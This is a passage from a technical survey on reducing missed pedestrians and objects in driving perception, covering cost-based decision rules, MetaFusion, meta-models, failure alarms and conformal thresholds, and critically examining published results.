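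Some of the errors come from dividing by very small numbers. Suppose a pixel near the top of the image has a probability of 0.99 for sky and 0.0001 for pavement, and the frequencies of the two classes are 0.60 and 0.00001. Dividing probability by frequency gives 1.65 for sky and 10 for pavement, so the rule labels this sky pixel as pavement. Chan and colleagues found many scattered errors of this kind, even though they had smoothed the frequencies and set a minimum of 0.00001.

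One average frequency for the whole image avoids these extremes but can miss people in unusual places. The researchers cropped a photograph so that a person appeared where the training images rarely showed one. With average frequencies, the rule labelled the person as a road sign. With frequencies for each position, it found nearly the whole person. This is a single constructed case. The correction also makes sense only if the network has learned where in the image each class tends to appear. This network could have learned that, because each output pixel depended on up to two-thirds of the image.

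### Who sets the costs

The maximum-likelihood rule belongs to a larger family of cost-based decision rules. Let $c(k', k)$ be the cost of predicting class $k'$ when the true class is $k$, with no cost for a correct prediction. A cost-based rule chooses the class with the lowest expected cost:

$$\hat{y}_z = \arg\min_{k'} \sum_{k} c(k', k)\, f_z(k)$$

If every mistake costs the same, this is the standard rule of choosing the most probable class. If a mistake costs $1/p_z(k)$, where $k$ is the true class, it is the maximum-likelihood rule. (The cost formula in the paper on the Volkswagen images uses the frequency of the predicted class instead, which doesn't lead to this rule.)

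In the road example, the penalty is 1/0.01 = 100 for overlooking a person and 1/0.33 = 3 for overlooking road. Labelling the pixel "road" has an expected penalty of 0.08 × 100 = 8, and labelling it "person" has an expected penalty of 0.90 × 3 = 2.7. The other classes add the same amount to both. Only the ratio between penalties matters, so the rule treats overlooking a person as 33 times as bad as overlooking road.

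Rottmann and colleagues present this as a way to avoid deciding by hand how serious each kind of error is. But rarity is a poor substitute for importance. In Cityscapes, walls, fences and poles are about as rare as pedestrians, so the rule would treat overlooking a fence about as seriously as overlooking a person. When Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) applied the rule to Cityscapes in *MetaFusion*, they therefore merged the 19 classes into eight categories. Pedestrians and riders became one "human" category, which was much rarer than the others. Choosing this grouping is itself a decision about how serious each kind of error is.

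Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, argue that the standard rule is also an ethical choice, because it treats mistaking a person for road as no worse than mistaking a building for a tree. To show how much the choice matters, they wrote two deliberately extreme tables rating how bad each mistake is, from 1 to 1,000. The "altruistic" table gives priority to everyone in traffic, especially pedestrians, and the "egoistic" table only to the car's passenger. They applied both to the same segmentation network on Cityscapes.

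The results below are for person pixels in the part of the image where road is the most common class. Precision is the share of predicted person pixels that are correct, and recall is the share of real person pixels that the network finds. The last two columns are calculated from precision and recall.

| Costs | Precision | Recall | Missed pixels per 1,000 real ones | False pixels per 1,000 real ones |
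|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 41.1% | 99.8% | 2 | 1,429 |
| Equal (standard rule) | 89.9% | 95.0% | 50 | 107 |
| Egoistic | 93.9% | 70.1% | 299 | 46 |

Chan and colleagues discuss three ways to choose a table but don't recommend a particular one. The choice could follow a moral rule, a comparison of the consequences of different tables, or a public poll, though answers may differ between cultures. For the moral rule, they cite a German government commission that wanted the protection of people to take precedence over all other utilitarian considerations. Read strictly, this would forbid the network from ever mistaking a person for something else. No finite cost can guarantee that, and an infinite cost would make the network label the whole image "person", because a softmax probability is never exactly zero. Any usable system therefore has some risk of missing a person, and someone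 has to decide how much is acceptable.

### MetaFusion step by step

MetaFusion combines the maximum-likelihood rule with a filter for false positives:

1. Label the image twice from the same network output, once with the standard rule and once with the maximum-likelihood rule.
2. Collect every "human" segment from the maximum-likelihood version that shares no pixel with a "human" segment from the standard version. These segments are the candidates.
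3. Use a meta-model to predict whether each candidate overlaps a real person. It is a gradient boosting model with 56 features, most of them similar to MetaSeg's.
4. Copy the accepted candidates into the standard version and leave everything else unchanged.

The second step works because a class that is both the most probable and the rarest at a pixel still has the highest value after the division. Wherever "human" is the rarest category, the maximum-likelihood segments therefore contain all the standard ones, and any that overlaps no standard segment is new. But the maximum-likelihood segments are also larger, so one of them can join a detected pedestrian to an undetected one nearby. The joined segment overlaps a standard one and is not a candidate, so the second pedestrian remains missed.

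The simplest alternative is to weaken the division and use no filter. Chan and colleagues did this by replacing $p_z(y)$ with $(1-\alpha) + \alpha\, p_z(y)$, where the strength $\alpha$ ranges from 0 (the standard rule) to 1 (the full maximum-likelihood rule). In the road example, the pixel is still labelled "road" at a strength of 0.975, where "road" scores 2.6 and "person" 2.3. At 0.99 the label changes to "person", which scores 4.0 against 2.7 for "road".

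They tested both approaches on the 500 Cityscapes validation images, using the weaker and stronger network types from the original MetaSeg study. The table shows the number of missed and false "human" segments under the zero-overlap rule. One segment can contain several people.

| Network | Strength | Missed, no filter | False, no filter | Missed, MetaFusion | False, MetaFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
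| Weaker | 0 (standard) | 839 | 865 | 839 | 865 |
| Weaker | 0.9 | 631 | 1,644 | 720 | 1,167 |
| Weaker | 0.99 | 496 | 2,827 | 611 | 1,247 |
| Weaker | 1 | 476 | 4,885 | 553 | 1,606 |
| Stronger | 0 (standard) | 679 | 774 | 679 | 774 |
| Stronger | 0.9 | 530 | 1,314 | 614 | 1,055 |
| Stronger | 0.99 | 433 | 2,068 | 549 | 1,103 |
| Stronger | 1 | 421 | 3,003 | 508 | 1,272 |

At full strength and without a filter, the weaker network recovered 363 of the 839 missed segments but added 4,020 false ones, or 11 for each recovery. The filter removed 82% of these false segments and kept 79% of the recoveries, leaving 2.6 false segments per recovery. It also preserved the rest of the segmentation, with mean IoU falling only from 68.4% to 68.0%, compared with 60.0% without the filter.

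MetaFusion also beats unfiltered division at a lower strength. For the weaker network, MetaFusion at a strength of 0.99 missed fewer segments and produced fewer false ones than the unfiltered rule at 0.9. For the stronger network, MetaFusion at full strength also beat that rule on both counts, but by a small margin (508 missed and 1,272 false, compared with 530 and 1,314).

The best choice depends on how much worse a missed person is than a false one. Based on the counts for all the strengths tested, MetaFusion is best for the weaker network if a missed segment is between about 1.7 and 21 times as bad as a false one. For the stronger network, the range is about 2.5 to 10. The standard rule is better below these ranges, and the unfiltered rule is better above them because the filter rejects too many real people. A more lenient filter would probably raise the upper end.

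Without a filter, raising the strength from 0.995 to 1 isn't worthwhile, because it recovered only 9 more segments for the weaker network and added 1,730 false ones. At 0.995, the adjusted frequency can't fall below 0.005, so the division multiplies a probability by at most 200. At full strength, the multiplier can be far larger where people almost never appeared in training. The researchers saw many false segments near the image borders, and the filter could identify some of them by their position, its second most important feature.

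The most important feature by far was how much of a candidate's outline touches a bicycle. This makes sense because riders count as human. But the feature doesn't help identify a pedestrian alone on the road, so the filter may be better at keeping cyclists than pedestrians.

### When the total number of errors falls

MetaFusion always increased the total number of missed and false segments on Cityscapes, but it reduced the total in a simpler experiment with the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Chan and colleagues trained ten image classifiers, each with 90% of the examples of one class removed, and tested them on 1,000 images of each class. The table shows the average errors for the rare class.

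| Rule | Missed | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 611 | 39 | 650 |
| Maximum likelihood | 271 | 432 | 703 |
| MetaFusion | 415 | 143 | 558 |

Accuracy over all ten classes rose from 75.5% with the standard rule to 76.6% with maximum likelihood and 76.7% with MetaFusion.

The results probably differ from those on Cityscapes because of the class frequencies. The classifiers had learned that one class was rare, but in the test it was as common as the others, so dividing by the training frequencies corrected a real mistake. In Cityscapes, people are probably about as rare in the validation images as in the training images, so the frequencies the network learned were roughly right. The method may therefore reduce the total number of errors if the important class is more common in use than in training, for example when a car trained mostly on motorways drives into a city. Otherwise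 it only replaces missed people with false detections of people.

### The detector version

A detector already computes many more boxes than it outputs, so it can become more sensitive without a new decision rule. Riedlinger and colleagues adapted MetaFusion to boxes in the 2021 version of their paper. They lowered the score threshold to 0.0001 on KITTI and 0.01 on COCO, which left about 100 boxes per image after NMS. A meta-model then estimated the probability that each box was correct, and they thresholded this probability instead of the score to choose which boxes to output.

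They tested the method with YOLOv3 on the 1,152 KITTI pedestrians mentioned earlier. The table shows roughly how many false pedestrian boxes remained when the threshold allowed at most 50 missed pedestrians.

| What the threshold applies to | False pedestrian boxes |
|---|---|
| Detector's score | 1,200 |
| Meta-model with dropout features | 600–700 |
| Meta-model with gradient features | 600–700 |
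| Meta-model with dropout, gradient and MetaDetect features | 450 |

At about 1,100 false boxes, the meta-models missed almost no pedestrians, while the score still missed more than 50. This suggests that YOLOv3 had computed a usable box for nearly every pedestrian, but the result would look the same if the count left out pedestrians without such a box. When misses and false boxes counted equally, the score made the fewest errors, around 350 in total, and the meta-models were only slightly worse. The meta-models did better when misses mattered more.

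At low thresholds, where few boxes are lost, the meta-models with gradient features reached an mAP only one or two percentage points higher than the score did, and the meta-model with only dropout features was about level with the score. At thresholds of 0.5 and above, the meta-models with gradient features led by much more, but this overstates their benefit. YOLOv3's scores on KITTI were far too low for how often its boxes were right, so a score threshold of 0.5 discarded many correct boxes. A developer could fix much of that by lowering the threshold.

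The 2023 version of the paper illustrates the benefit with a street scene in which real objects and false boxes both have scores below 0.3. No score threshold recovers all the real objects without also accepting false boxes. Riedlinger and colleagues found that a wide range of thresholds on the gradient-based confidence keeps all the real objects and excludes the false boxes. This is a single image, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

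### Objects that remain missed

A missed object can be recovered only if the network gave its class a raised probability in at least some of its pixels. Suppose a pedestrian's pixels have a "person" probability of 0.001, at a position where the frequency of people is 0.01. Dividing the probability by the frequency gives 0.1, compared with about 3 for road, so the pixels are still labeled road. Even the full maximum-likelihood rule left 57% of the weaker network's missed segments undetected, and 62% of the stronger network's. A higher penalty for overlooking people would recover some of them, but it would also label more of the background as people.

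This limit matters more as networks become more confident. At full strength, MetaFusion recovered 34% of the segments missed by the weaker network, but only 25% of those missed by the stronger one. Chan and colleagues explain that a confident network produces fewer candidates, which also leaves fewer examples for training the filter. At a strength of 0.9, the filter even increased the number of false segments per recovery for the stronger network, from 3.6 to 4.3.

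The filter also discards real people. At full strength, it rejected 77 of the 363 segments recovered for the weaker network and 87 of the 258 recovered for the stronger one. Even an accepted candidate may cover little of the person, because one correct pixel is enough to count as a recovery. In the street scene the researchers show, the recovered people are small and barely visible.

Lowering the score threshold helps find a missed object only if a candidate box fits it. Riedlinger and colleagues apply NMS before the meta-model, so if NMS deletes the only good box for a pedestrian in a crowd, a lower threshold can't recover that pedestrian.

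Riedlinger and colleagues warn that a meta-model adds another component that could fail and needs extensive testing, particularly under changed conditions, before use in a safety-critical system. The danger is greater for their detector version than for segmentation. MetaFusion for segments only adds people to the standard result, so if its filter fails in fog, the additional people are lost but those found by the standard rule remain. In the detector version, the meta-model's probability replaces the score, so a bad estimate can delete a pedestrian whom the detector had found with high confidence. A developer could avoid this by keeping every box that passes the normal score threshold and using the meta-model only to add boxes from below it, but this would also keep the detector's confident false positives.

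## Finding missed objects with internal features, other frames and second models

Some missed objects leave no usable trace among a network's candidates, so researchers have looked for evidence of them in the detector's internal features, neighbouring video frames, images from a second camera and the outputs of separate networks. Some of these methods, which date from 2017 to 2022 and used the detectors of that time, mark where an object is probably missing. Three methods from 2026 only warn that the detector has missed something somewhere in the image.

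### Excited regions in a sign detector

A convolutional network turns an image into feature maps, grids of numbers that show where certain patterns occur. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) observed in *Did You Miss the Sign?* that when a detector missed a traffic sign, its feature maps usually still had high values at the sign's position. They also had high values in places without a sign, so the researchers trained a second classifier to distinguish the two cases. It works in four steps:

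1. Take one feature map, find the highest value over all its channels at each position, and draw a box around each connected region of high values.
2. Ignore the parts of the image where the detector has already output a sign.
3. For each remaining region, record the highest value in each of 4,640 channels, which come from 33 feature maps.
4. Feed these numbers to a small neural network that classifies the region as a missed sign or an "imposter".

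In training, a region counted as a missed sign if its box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with an annotated sign. The alarm therefore marks a location that the detector can examine again.

Rahman and colleagues trained the detector and the classifier on Belgian street images, then tested them on other Belgian images and on German ones, with and without artificial rain and fog. For comparison, they trained an image classifier on the image regions inside the candidate boxes that the detector rejected. The table shows the share of alarms that were correct when each method caught 80% of the missed signs on its list.

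| Conditions | Internal features, Belgium | Internal features, Germany | Rejected candidates, Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.0% | 90.8% | 49.0% |
| Rain | 89.1% | 83.0% | 40.8% |
| Fog | 76.5% | 79.3% | 26.0% |

The detector missed 25% of the Belgian signs in normal conditions, 50% in rain and 60% in fog. Lowering the score threshold enough to bring the rain and fog figures back to 25% would have meant accepting every candidate. The internal features look much better, but the two methods in the table used different lists of regions. The rejected candidates may have included many more places without a sign, which would lower the share of correct alarms for any classifier.

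The 80% is also measured only on missed signs with an excited region that fits them, because the classifier examines only excited regions. If 70% of missed signs had such a region, the alarm would find 0.8 × 70% = 56% of all missed signs. Rahman and colleagues write that the regions are present most of the time, but they don't give a percentage.

### Disagreement between frames and between cameras

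Detectors often find a car in one video frame and lose it in the next, although the image has hardly changed. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) used this inconsistency in *Failing to Learn* to find missed cars without annotations. A tracker follows each detected car from frame to frame by its appearance. If a track continues but no detection overlaps it by at least 50%, the method flags the track's current position as a place where the detector may have missed a car.

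The second cue needs a stereo camera, which takes two pictures from slightly different positions. An algorithm estimates how far each part of the scene shifts between them, and the method uses these shifts to transfer detections from the right picture to the left. A transferred box with no matching detection in the left picture is also a hypothesis.

Many hypotheses are wrong because the tracker has drifted, the shift estimate is poor, or the original detection was false. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, therefore classifies each hypothesis. Its 11 features include the hypothesis's position, size and confidence, and how many detections and other hypotheses overlap it and by how much. For tracks, it also uses the track's length.

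The researchers trained the whole system on images from a video game and tested it on real KITTI videos. The table gives the average precision, which is 1 if every real miss ranks above every wrong hypothesis.

| Detector | Frames, all hypotheses | Frames, random forest | Stereo, all hypotheses | Stereo, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
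| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

RRC was the most accurate of the three detectors, and most of its inconsistencies were real misses even without the random forest. The two cues also often found different cars. For RRC, the frame cue flagged 1,335 errors and the stereo cue 1,509, but only 493 were flagged by both.

Average precision here describes how well the random forest sorts the hypotheses, so a missed car without a hypothesis doesn't lower it. The benefit is smaller when measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and takes every annotated car into account. Adding the flagged cars to RRC's output raised its F1 score from 84.0% to 87.5%, while Faster R-CNN's rose only from 80.2% to 81.0%.

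Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't find a car that the detector never detects. A late detection can be nearly as bad. In their example, a car pulls out of a driveway and the detector finds it ten frames later, when a collision may already have happened. The tracker could not have helped during those ten frames, and the stereo cue could have helped only if the detector had found the car in the other stereo image.

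### Filling gaps in a track

*False Negative Reduction in Video Instance Segmentation using Uncertainty Estimates* (Maag, 2021) also puts the missing object back into the output. Instance segmentation networks find each object separately and mark its pixels. If a tracked object disappears from the output, Maag's method estimates its current position from earlier ones, as the tracker for segments does, and moves its last mask there. It does this for up to ten frames, or about one second, and needs at least two earlier positions. It skips the new mask if an existing one covers almost exactly the same area.

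On nine KITTI videos, the method added 11,787 masks to the 19,239 that Mask R-CNN predicted with no score threshold. About two-thirds of the combined masks did not reach an IoU of 0.5 with any real object. A meta-model then removes likely false positives, as in MetaFusion. The constructed masks have no class probabilities of their own, so the meta-model relies on size, shape, estimated depth, movement and the object's average score in earlier frames.

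Maag compared the complete method with an ordinary score threshold, using two networks on KITTI and on MOT, a set of pedestrian videos. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the area under the precision-recall curve rose by between one and three percentage points in all four cases. For Mask R-CNN on MOT, it fell slightly at IoU thresholds of 0.3 and below. Part of the gain may come from the meta-model, which also ranks the network's own masks and may do so better than the score, but the comparison does not show how much.

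The filled gaps seem to have contributed little. The number of objects that the system followed for at least 80% of their time in view rose from 204 to 205 of 219 with Mask R-CNN on KITTI, and from 124 to 129 with YOLACT, a faster but weaker network.

In individual cases, the method does find objects that lowering the threshold would not recover. Maag shows a small, distant car for which YOLACT predicted no mask in some frames, even with the threshold at zero. The method filled two of the three gaps in the car's track, but could not fill the first because it did not yet have two earlier positions.

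The test leaves out objects that the network never found and the frames before an object's first detection. These made up at most 2.2% of the annotated objects for Mask R-CNN but up to 17.6% for YOLACT. YOLACT, the weaker network, therefore has more misses that tracking cannot repair.

### Depth as a second opinion

An object that stands out from the road in three dimensions may be recognisable as an obstacle even if its colour or texture is unfamiliar. Maag and Rottmann (2022) used this idea in *False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation*. One network estimates the distance of every pixel from a single ordinary image. A second network receives only this depth map and labels each pixel as foreground, meaning people and vehicles, or background. The method then combines the result with the output of the original segmentation network:

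$$\hat{s}_z = \begin{cases} \hat{y}_z & \text{if } \hat{y}_z \text{ is a foreground class} \\ \arg\max_{y \in \text{foreground}} f_z(y) & \text{if } \hat{y}_z \text{ is background and } g_z > 0.5 \\ \text{background} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $g_z$ is the foreground probability that the depth branch gives to pixel $z$. Suppose the original network gives a pixel probabilities of 0.95 for road, 0.03 for car and 0.02 for person. If the depth branch gives $g_z = 0.8$, the method labels the pixel "car". A meta-model again removes likely false positives. The method needs no earlier frame, so it could find an object that the original network has never detected.

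Maag and Rottmann trained everything except the depth network on Cityscapes. They tested on Cityscapes and on three datasets that differ from it. A2D2 includes motorways and country roads, LostAndFound has small obstacles on the road, and India Driving has animals and auto rickshaws. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for one of the two depth networks they tried. The original networks also had a meta-model, so this comparison is fairer than one with a score threshold alone.

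| Test images | DeepLabv3+ | DeepLabv3+ with depth | DualGCNet | DualGCNet with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 94.3% | 97.1% | 91.9% | 95.9% |
| A2D2 | 68.7% | 80.2% | 48.6% | 42.2% |
| LostAndFound | 40.1% | 46.2% | 36.8% | 42.3% |
| India Driving | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% | 92.2% |

At equal precision, the method increased recall by up to 2.7 percentage points on Cityscapes and up to 13.2 points on the other datasets. But it made the overall segmentation less accurate in nearly every case, because the depth branch produces imprecise outlines. With DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes, mean IoU fell by 4.7 points.

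DualGCNet clearly failed on A2D2. Retraining only the meta-model with about 100 A2D2 images raised the value in the table from 42.2% to 82.6%. The meta-model had evidently caused most of the failure, even though the networks before it had never been trained on such roads.

It is less clear that depth itself caused the gains. The depth branch adds a second segmentation network with a strong architecture, and the comparison doesn't test a second network that uses the ordinary image, which might have found some of the same objects. The depth map also comes from the same photograph as the segmentation, so a pedestrian hidden in darkness is likely to be missing from both.

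### What one alarm per image can mean

Instead of searching for places, a monitor can answer one question per image: has the detector missed anything? It then has no regions to define and only one chance per image to raise a false alarm. The answer is worth less, though. Suppose an image contains 20 objects and the detector misses each with an independent probability of 5%. The probability of at least one miss is

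$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

An alarm that went off on every such image would be right 64% of the time. Even a perfect alarm would go off on nearly two images in three, and a car could not brake that often. A correct alarm also adds little information. The images average 1 missed object overall and 1.56 when at least one is missed, and the alarm doesn't show whether a missed object is a distant parked car or a child in front of the bumper.

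Real misses are not independent, because fog or darkness can cause many in the same image. The same number of misses then affects fewer images, and each correct alarm corresponds to more misses on average.

The number of objects can also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose half the images contain 2 objects and half contain 20, and each object has the same 5% probability of being missed. About 10% of the images with 2 objects then contain a miss, compared with 64% of those with 20. A monitor that only counted objects would have an AUROC of 0.79, although it would use no information about where or when this detector fails. An evaluation of an image-level alarm should therefore include object count as a baseline.

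### Comparing a detector with a foundation model

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) apply an image-level alarm to missed people in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (KGFP), published in March. They use two existing networks without changing them. One is the detector YOLOv8. The other is DINO, a vision foundation model, which learned general descriptions of images without human labels. KGFP turns YOLOv8's internal features, combined with DINO's description, into a list of 64 numbers, $e_{pr}$. It turns DINO's description alone into another list, $e_{wk}$, and measures how well the two point in the same direction:

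$$s = \frac{e_{pr} \cdot e_{wk}}{\lVert e_{pr} \rVert\, \lVert e_{wk} \rVert}$$

Training raises $s$ for images in which YOLOv8 found every person and lowers it for images in which it missed at least one. In use, KGFP accepts an image if $s$ is above 0.843 and rejects it otherwise. It does not change YOLOv8's boxes or show where any missed person is.

In COCO photographs with people, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people overall and 84.5% of the people in images that KGFP accepted. KGFP separated the two kinds of image with an AUROC of 92.9%.

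The higher recall is hard to interpret without knowing how many images KGFP rejects, which Zimmermann and colleagues don't report. They set the threshold to reject 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone, but this doesn't determine how many of the other images KGFP rejects. From the published figures, we can calculate that at least 24% of the people are in rejected images. The test images contain 10,777 people, of whom YOLOv8 found about 6,930. Even if all of those it found were in accepted images, a recall of 84.5% means that the accepted images contain at most about 6,930/0.845 = 8,200 people. The true share in rejected images is higher than 24%, because KGFP also rejects some images in which YOLOv8 found everyone.

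KGFP thus sends a quarter or more of the people to another system, such as a human operator. That may be acceptable for a camera on a building site but probably not for a car in traffic. The 56.6% reduction in overlooked people that Zimmermann and colleagues report is the fall in the miss rate from 35.7% to 15.5% among accepted images. KGFP itself does not find any of the people YOLOv8 missed.

Methods that only flag unfamiliar images were almost useless here, because detectors often miss people in ordinary photographs. Their recall among accepted images was 65.1% to 65.5%. A classifier trained on DINO's description alone reached 69.1%, which shows that the monitor needs information from the detector. Replacing the direction comparison with an ordinary classifier gave 83.7%, so the comparison contributed less than one point. The study doesn't include a classifier trained in the same way on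 YOLOv8's features alone, so it is uncertain how much the foundation model adds.

The researchers expected the two lists of numbers to differ more for an unfamiliar image, which would trigger the alarm. The results only partly support this. In photographs of rain, snow and fog, recall among accepted images rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. In cartoons it rose from 13.2% to 19.3%, so YOLOv8 still missed about four out of five people in the images that KGFP accepted. The average over six unfamiliar kinds of image was 34.2%, although the researchers write in their conclusion that KGFP achieves 85% in such images too.

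### Alarms from several layers and several frames

The method in *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, June 2026) predicts whether a detector has missed any annotated vehicle or person in an image, without using a foundation model. It averages the detector's internal features over the whole image at four stages of processing, and a small network learns how much weight to give each stage. Earlier monitors of this kind mostly used only the last stage.

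| Detector and images | AUROC, last stage | AUROC, LFA | Error images that LFA missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.891 | 0.912 | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.793 | 0.842 | 19.9% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.774 | 0.805 | 13.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.697 | 0.716 | 3.1% |

BDD100K is a larger and more varied collection of driving images than KITTI. The last row has the lowest AUROC but also the fewest missed errors. This could happen if the alarm went off on most images, but Keser and Knoll don't report how often it went off when nothing was missing.

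They attribute some false alarms on KITTI to incomplete annotations and suggest that LFA may have identified real gaps in perception. Their two examples don't support that suggestion, because in both the detector had found the unlabelled objects (some distant vehicles and a bicycle).

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) applies the same idea to a LiDAR detector and adds earlier frames. At each frame, it records the mean, standard deviation, maximum and two percentiles of every channel in the detector's early and middle layers. A small network then processes these statistics over four frames, or 1.5 seconds. The alarm covers only road users up to 50 metres ahead in a corridor 11 metres wide. This partly solves the problem of the coarse unit, because a missed car on a side street no longer counts.

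An error occurred in 918 of the 6,019 test frames, or 15%. The table compares TRIM with an otherwise identical version that uses a single frame. The last row is calculated from the other figures.

| | Single frame | Four frames |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.686 | 0.704 |
| Error-free frames flagged, to catch 95% of errors | 81.8% | 75.9% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 17% | 18% |

An alarm on every frame would be right 15% of the time, and TRIM is barely better than that at this setting. The extra frames raise AUROC by 1.8 points, which is less than the 3.2-point difference between TRIM's results on two sets of scenes from the same dataset. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend TRIM as a lightweight additional signal, not as a standalone alarm.

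They also tested the detector's highest score in each frame as a warning. Its AUROC was 0.436, worse than chance. Their explanation is that frames with errors tend to contain more objects, so at least one is more likely to have a high score. This suggests that object count matters in real data as well, but they did not test it as a baseline.

### Failures that both sources share

None of these methods adds a different kind of sensor. The internal features come from the detector that missed the object, and tracking relies on that same detector to have found the object a moment earlier. DINO and the depth network are separate models, but they receive the same image. A second source helps only when it doesn't also miss the object.

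Suppose two models each miss 5% of objects. If $p$ is this probability and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss the same object is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\, p\,(1-p)$$

| Correlation | Objects that both miss | First model's misses that the second finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 38% |

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured such correlations in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* They trained image classifiers with different data, architectures and starting values. Even the errors of the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.6. A special training objective could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional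 digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, though the errors were still far from independent. These were small academic datasets, so the 0.6 may not apply to missed pedestrians. But there is no reason to assume that models miss pedestrians independently, since small, distant and half-hidden people are hard for any camera-based model to detect.

A LiDAR-based detector and a camera-based detector probably share fewer failures than two camera-based detectors do. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compares three detectors of each kind on pedestrians. How well the camera detectors did depended strongly on the pedestrian's distance and apparent size, with little difference among the three. The LiDAR detectors depended more on the pedestrian's speed and other attributes, and differed more from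 one another. This evidence is indirect, because two detectors can depend on different factors and still miss the same person.

Some conditions disable both sensors at once. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that strong light can overexpose the camera and saturate the LiDAR at the same time, which significantly increased safety violations in the driving systems it tested. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults, such as frozen or delayed frames, that corrupt the data before the system combines it. Two detectors that receive the same frozen scene could agree perfectly and both miss a pedestrian who has since stepped into the road.

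*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures the overlap between a camera detector and a LiDAR detector by running them separately and sorting every annotated object into four groups: found by both, by the camera only, by the LiDAR only, or by neither. In a vehicle, where there are no annotations, comparing the two detectors can reveal objects that only one of them found, mixed with false positives, but not objects that both missed. Developers can count those only in annotated images, and the count leaves out any object that the annotators also missed.

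## Choosing thresholds and bounding error rates

If a meta-model gives a box a 20% chance of being correct, the system has to decide whether to keep the box, discard it or send it to a person for review. The best choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A developer may also want to limit in advance how many errors get through. Conformal methods do this by setting the threshold with labelled images not used in training.

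### The cost of discarding a correct box

When a system discards a correct box, it turns a detected object into a missed one. Let $p$ be the probability that a box is correct, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a missed object and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a false box. Keeping the box has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and discarding it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Discarding is therefore cheaper if

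$$p < \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed object and a false box are equally harmful, the system should keep a box when its probability of being correct is above 0.5. If a missed object has a loss of 10 and a false box a loss of 1, this threshold drops to 1/11, or about 0.09, so the system should keep many boxes that are probably false. Suppose a person can also check a box at a loss of 0.3 and always decides correctly. Review then has the lowest expected loss for any box whose probability of being correct is between 0.03 and 0.70.

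| Probability that the box is correct | Cost of keeping | Cost of discarding | Best choice without review | Best choice with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.20 | discard | discard |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.00 | keep | review |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 8.00 | keep | keep |

This rule works only with calibrated probabilities, since estimates that are too low would make the system discard boxes that it should keep.

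Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, start from the same two costs but consider them hard to quantify. They instead let the user set a budget, such as keeping at least 95% of the correct boxes, and find the threshold that removes the most false boxes while meeting it. A user more concerned about false boxes can instead set the share of them to remove.

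They tested this with the detector EfficientDet on KITTI, BDD100K and CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. They ranked the boxes by a weighted sum of two uncertainties, the entropy of the class probabilities and the detector's estimate of its coordinate error relative to box size. When keeping 95% of the correct boxes, the method removed about 72% of the false boxes on KITTI, 38% on BDD100K and 46% on CODA. Using a single uncertainty without recalibration or scaling removed at most 15% on KITTI and 2% on BDD100K. Monte Carlo dropout made the detector five times slower, and the location uncertainty it produced received almost no weight in the optimised sum.

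Whether such a filter is worthwhile depends on how many false boxes the detector produces. On BDD100K, it removed 18% of all boxes, or roughly 150 false and 30 correct ones per 1,000. On KITTI, where the detector made few false detections, it removed 7%, or roughly 22 false and 48 correct ones per 1,000. If a missed object is 10 times as bad as a false box, the filter does more harm than good on both datasets. On BDD100K, losing the 30 correct boxes would be as bad as keeping 300 false ones, and the filter removes only 150. It would help on BDD100K if a miss were less than about five times as bad as a false box, and on KITTI only if a false box were more than twice as bad as a miss.

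Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues derive a similar condition for the F1 score, which weights both kinds of error equally. BDD100K met the condition at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, but KITTI met it only at 0.8, where many more boxes count as false.

A 5% limit on lost correct boxes can also allow a large increase in missed objects. If a detector finds 900 of 1,000 objects, losing 5% of its correct boxes raises the number of missed objects from 100 to 145. The researchers appear to have chosen the thresholds using the labels of the same images on which they report results, so the share of correct boxes lost on new images could be higher than 5%.

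### Calibration with held-out images

Conformal risk control adds a safety margin for new images. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, apply it to the pixels that a segmentation network misses. A setting $\lambda$ controls how cautious the output is, and here a higher $\lambda$ means that the network marks more pixels as polyp. For each of $n$ labelled calibration images, the loss $L_i(\lambda)$ is the share of the real polyp's pixels that remain unmarked. The method chooses the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

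$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

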